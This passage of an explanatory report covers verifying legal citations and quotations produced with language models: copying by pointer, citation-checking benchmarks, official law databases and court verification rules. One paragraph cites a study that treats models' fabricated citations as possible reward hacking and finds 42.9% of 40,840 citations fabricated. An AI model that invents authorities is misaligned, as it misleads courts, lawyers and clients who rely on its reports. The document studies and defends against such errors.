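This division of labour suits authoritative records because it uses the model for subject knowledge and takes the exact wording from the official source. It still depends on the model having learned that a provision exists. For Bavarian state law, which probably appears less often in training data than federal law, the model's suggestions found only 3.3% of the relevant provisions, while the ordinary search found 4.3%.

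## Checking quotations and citations against the source

A model can miscopy a text it has just been given, so a system that takes its wording from the official source still needs a reliable way to copy it. The safest method is to have the model identify the passage and ordinary software copy it. If a model or a person has already written the quotation, someone has to check it, and software can do only part of the checking.

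### Four questions

| Question | What answers it | Can a program settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A lookup in an index of sources | Yes, if the index is complete |
| Is the wording exact? | A comparison with the official text | Yes |
| Is the version in force? | The dates of each version, or later decisions | Partly |
| Does the source support the claim? | Reading the source | Usually not |

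A lookup has to compare the case name as well as the numbers. A program that checked only the volume and page would have accepted the citation for the invented case *Varghese*, because a real case appears at that volume and page.

A failed lookup is weak evidence that a citation is fabricated if the index has gaps. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 40,840 citations written by language models against several academic indexes and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The study classified 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. It counted legal citations with no match in CourtListener as unverifiable, because a real case may be missing from the database.

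Comparing wording is simple once the program has the right text. The program should ignore line breaks and allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark their changes. It will then catch every "may" that should be "shall". But an exact quotation can still mislead. The invented provision from an earlier section begins, "The authority shall not disclose the record to a third party". A brief could quote "disclose the record to a third party" exactly and claim that the law requires disclosure.

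For a statute, a program can pick the version in force on a given date if the official source records when each version took effect. Someone still has to decide which date matters, such as the day of the conduct or the day of the trial. For a court decision, the checker has to find out whether a later court overruled it, and on which point. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that CourtListener does not record this.

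### Why the model should not retype the record

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce passages exactly from long documents they were given. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three leading commercial and open models tested, reproduced 56% of business contract clauses exactly, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B reproduced 16%.

These scores depend on copying accurately, but also on finding the right clause, stopping in the right place and putting the text into a fixed format. Extra training on the task raised Qwen3-8B's score to 96%, so most of its errors probably came from those other steps. But before that training, the model copied only 67% of random strings correctly, even though such strings offer little to misinterpret. In one case it changed a capital P to lowercase in the middle of a long key.

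*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that prevents the model from producing a quotation that is absent from the supplied documents. While the model is writing a quotation, the system blocks every token that would not continue some passage in those documents.

### Copying by pointer

A simpler design keeps the record out of the model's output altogether. mattyyeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a version developed at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices:

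1. A program divides the source documents into short passages and gives each one a unique reference.
2. A search finds passages that may answer the question, and the model receives them with their references.
3. The model writes its answer and gives a reference wherever it wants to quote.
4. A second program discards any quotation the model wrote, looks up the reference and inserts the stored passage. If the reference does not exist, the program rejects the quotation.
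5. The screen shows the inserted text in a blue box, apart from the model's own words.

For a statute, the reference could be the section number and the date of the version. The model could still give the wrong section, but it could not change "shall" to "may" in the boxed text.

The guarantee covers only the match between the box and the stored copy. If that copy is out of date or contains a scanning error, the box will reproduce the problem. The model can also choose an irrelevant passage or explain the right one badly. A correct passage may mislead if an exception is in the next section or the law defines one of its terms elsewhere. Showing the whole section with its effective date and links to the neighbouring sections would help, but no lookup can establish that the reader has everything relevant.

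In a test on 60 questions, mattyyeung found no altered text in the boxes. The share of answers with an invention outside the box fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven answers to one. The share with a relevant quotation rose only from 90% to 92%, or by about one answer. The test was small and used a private dataset, but this last result makes sense because copying by pointer doesn't improve the search.

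Other developers use similar designs. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which software divides the user's documents into sentences, the model cites the sentences it uses, and the software extracts the cited text. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) applies the idea to patient notes. One model marks the relevant sentences, another drafts a template for the answer, and the system fills the template with the marked sentences word for word.

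Choosing the passage remains the hard part. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions with exact passages from more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. They compared the words it selected with the words researchers had marked as relevant in 100 passages. The best model, a small one trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 53.6 out of 100, and the best general language model reached 48.7. People also find the choice difficult. In one passage of 4,700 characters, the researchers marked only a 92-character sentence, but they marked most of another passage retrieved for the same question. Requesting a statute by number avoids this difficulty.

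Hospitals have tried the method with treatment guidelines. In *SafeLLM* (2026), models that selected lines by number recovered more of the relevant text than models that copied it out. They also selected a lot of irrelevant text, and in one test only about 30% of the words they selected matched the reference answer. A hospital chatbot described in *Clean & Clear* (2025) found all the relevant guidance in its tests, but clinicians did not think line numbers alone were enough. They also wanted an explanation of why the model had chosen those lines, which the model has to provide.

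A compromise is to have the model write a short quotation and attach the document's reference, as *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) does with clinical guidelines. A program can then search the document for the quoted words. The model doesn't have to copy whole passages, but the search only detects miscopied text, which a pointer would prevent.

### Official law that programs can read

These designs need an official text that software can fetch by reference. GPO, which publishes US federal documents on its GovInfo website, offers an interface through which programs can request documents, as well as bulk downloads in XML, a format that labels each part of a document. In January 2026, it also opened a public preview of a server for AI models, as Price (2026) reports in *US Government Publishing (GPO) Office Begins Public Preview*. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard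 way for models to call outside tools. GPO chose MCP partly to avoid picking the "best" AI agent, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap*.

There is some evidence that such servers help. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) report in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* that MCP servers improved the accuracy of AI systems' data retrieval by 95%. However, accuracy could have started from a low base, and the work concerned government data in general, so the figure does not measure how often a model would fetch the right statute.

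Official coverage also has gaps. GPO's *March 2026 Release Notes* (2026) describe adding volumes of the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions, through volume 582, from 2017. A checker that searched only that series would report many later decisions as missing. GPO was still converting volumes of the *Statutes at Large* to XML. That series prints laws as Congress passed them, so an exact match does not prove that the text is still in force.

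Court opinions are harder to obtain. The US federal courts' own system charges by the page, and *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that commercial services can charge up to $100 for one search. Canada's free database, CanLII, has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, but it does not allow access by automated agents, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. An open-source agent therefore cannot use it to check a brief.

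### The Princeton test of citation checkers

For *Who Checks the Citations?*, researchers at Princeton University tested how well AI systems find false citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 model-written statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. They used 390 of the 1,300 items for the test.

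Five models checked the excerpts, first without tools and then as *agents*, which could take up to 30 steps to look up citations, read opinions and search the web. In the table, *recall* is the share of errors a model flagged, and *precision* is the share of its flags that were right.

| Model | Recall without search | Recall with search | Precision without search | Precision with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
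| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% |

Search helped every model find more errors, but three of the five also became less precise. Many of the false flags were on genuine cases that CourtListener lacks. Of the 132 such citations in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, while GPT-5, which often looked for the case elsewhere, flagged 25%.

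The figures above come from a revision published in June 2026. The May draft of *Who Checks the Citations?* gave GPT-5 a recall of 82.8% and an F1 score of 60.5%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, so those two numbers imply the precision:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.605 \times 0.828}{2 \times 0.828 - 0.605} \approx 48\%$$

In June, GPT-5's precision was lower, at 40.8%, and its F1 score was 55.0%. A law clerk who received 100 flags from it would find about 41 errors and 59 correct citations, and would have to look up all 100 to tell them apart. The agent would also have missed about one error in six.

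The proportion of false flags would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 found 84 and raised about 122 false flags. If errors were a tenth as common and the number of false flags stayed the same, only about 8 of its 130 flags, or 6%, would be correct.

Some flags that looked false had caught real mistakes in the original briefs. The researchers list 17, mostly misspelt names and wrong digits, such as 216 F.3d 659 for 276 F.3d 659. They added these to the answer key, so the precision of 40.8% already counts them as correct flags. One of the 17, "so theoretical and broad" for "so abstract and sweeping", closely resembles the errors the researchers planted, so the lawyer may not have made it.

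The next table shows recall for each kind of error. The last column is for Claude Code, a commercial agent the researchers added in June and ran with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model.

| Error | Example | GPT-5, May | GPT-5, June | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | A reporter series that does not exist | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | One case's name with another's citation | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
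| Wrong page within the case | Page 511 for page 514 | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | "resides within" for "falls within" | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content | A limit to Kansas law that the case does not contain | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score on nonexistent citations is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave them implausible volumes, series or pages, while language models usually invent more believable ones. The changes between May and June are also based on a small sample, since the June test appears to contain only 42 altered quotations.

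Claude Code found fewer errors than GPT-5, but 76.1% of its flags were right, which gave it the best F1 score, 68.8%. It would suit a clerk with little time, but GPT-5 would be better for one who wanted to miss as few errors as possible. Claude Code's percentages match the number of errors of each type in the May test more closely than those in the June test, so GPT-5's May results may be the fairer comparison.

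None of the five error types covers a case that a later court has overruled, so even a perfect score would not establish whether the law is still in force.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Liu and colleagues say GPT-5 did poorly on page numbers in May because free databases often leave out the official ones. That is part of the explanation, but models also struggle when they have the page. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a paragraph from a court opinion or brief, together with the text it cited, and asked whether the text supported the claim. Some citations were correct. In others, Verma had substituted a different case or a different page of the same case.

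The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the substitute was an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5 caught 55.5% in opinions and wrongly rejected 11.6% of correct citations. The models tended to accept a page because it concerned the same dispute. In one example, the paragraph quoted a rule about reading statements in context, but the supplied page described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page, and its output incorrectly stated that the page contained a sentence to that effect.

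A string comparison would have prevented many of these mistakes. In 92% of GPT-5's misses that involved a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page. So it makes sense to run the comparison first and use a model only for the remaining claims. Verma also told the models to look for the quoted words and check the specific page. This raised GPT-5's recall on opinions to 68.8%, but GPT-5 then rejected 16.9% of correct citations.

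The true recall may be a little higher, because a substituted page can support the claim by chance. Legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with the intended answers 84% to 88% of the time. GPT-6 and Gemini 4 are newer than the models tested and may do better.

### Duties to verify

Courts leave the final check to the people who file the documents. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. That wording clearly covers the first of the four questions but is less explicit about whether the law is still in force or supports the argument.

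Verma bases a lawyer's duty to check that an authority supports the claim on older professional rules, the American Bar Association's Model Rules 1.1 on competence and 3.3 on honesty towards courts. In 2024, a federal court in Ohio warned in *SASC v. School Supply Connection* that it would disregard case citations that did not give a specific page. Requiring a page number does not prevent errors, but it shows the reader where to check for them.

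Opposing lawyers may also have a reason to check citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court penalised a lawyer for invented authorities but refused to make the lawyer pay the other side, because the other side had not alerted the court to the false citations and seemed to have learned of them only when the court raised the problem.

People without lawyers may not know about any of these duties. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that New Jersey's December 2024 guide for people who represent themselves does not mention AI. They suggest that courts explain the risk, provide free checking tools and consider screening documents automatically when people file them. Given the precision of the agents in the Princeton test, a flag should prompt a human check rather than rejection of the filing.

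We don't yet have good evidence on whether verification rules reduce errors. One federal judge wrote in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", but that is an impression from individual cases. The fall in recorded cases during 2026 has several possible causes, and Florida's rule is too recent to explain much of it. A new rule could even raise the count at first by making judges look harder. Researchers could get better evidence by checking every citation in random samples of filings from before and after the rule, in Florida and in a state without one.
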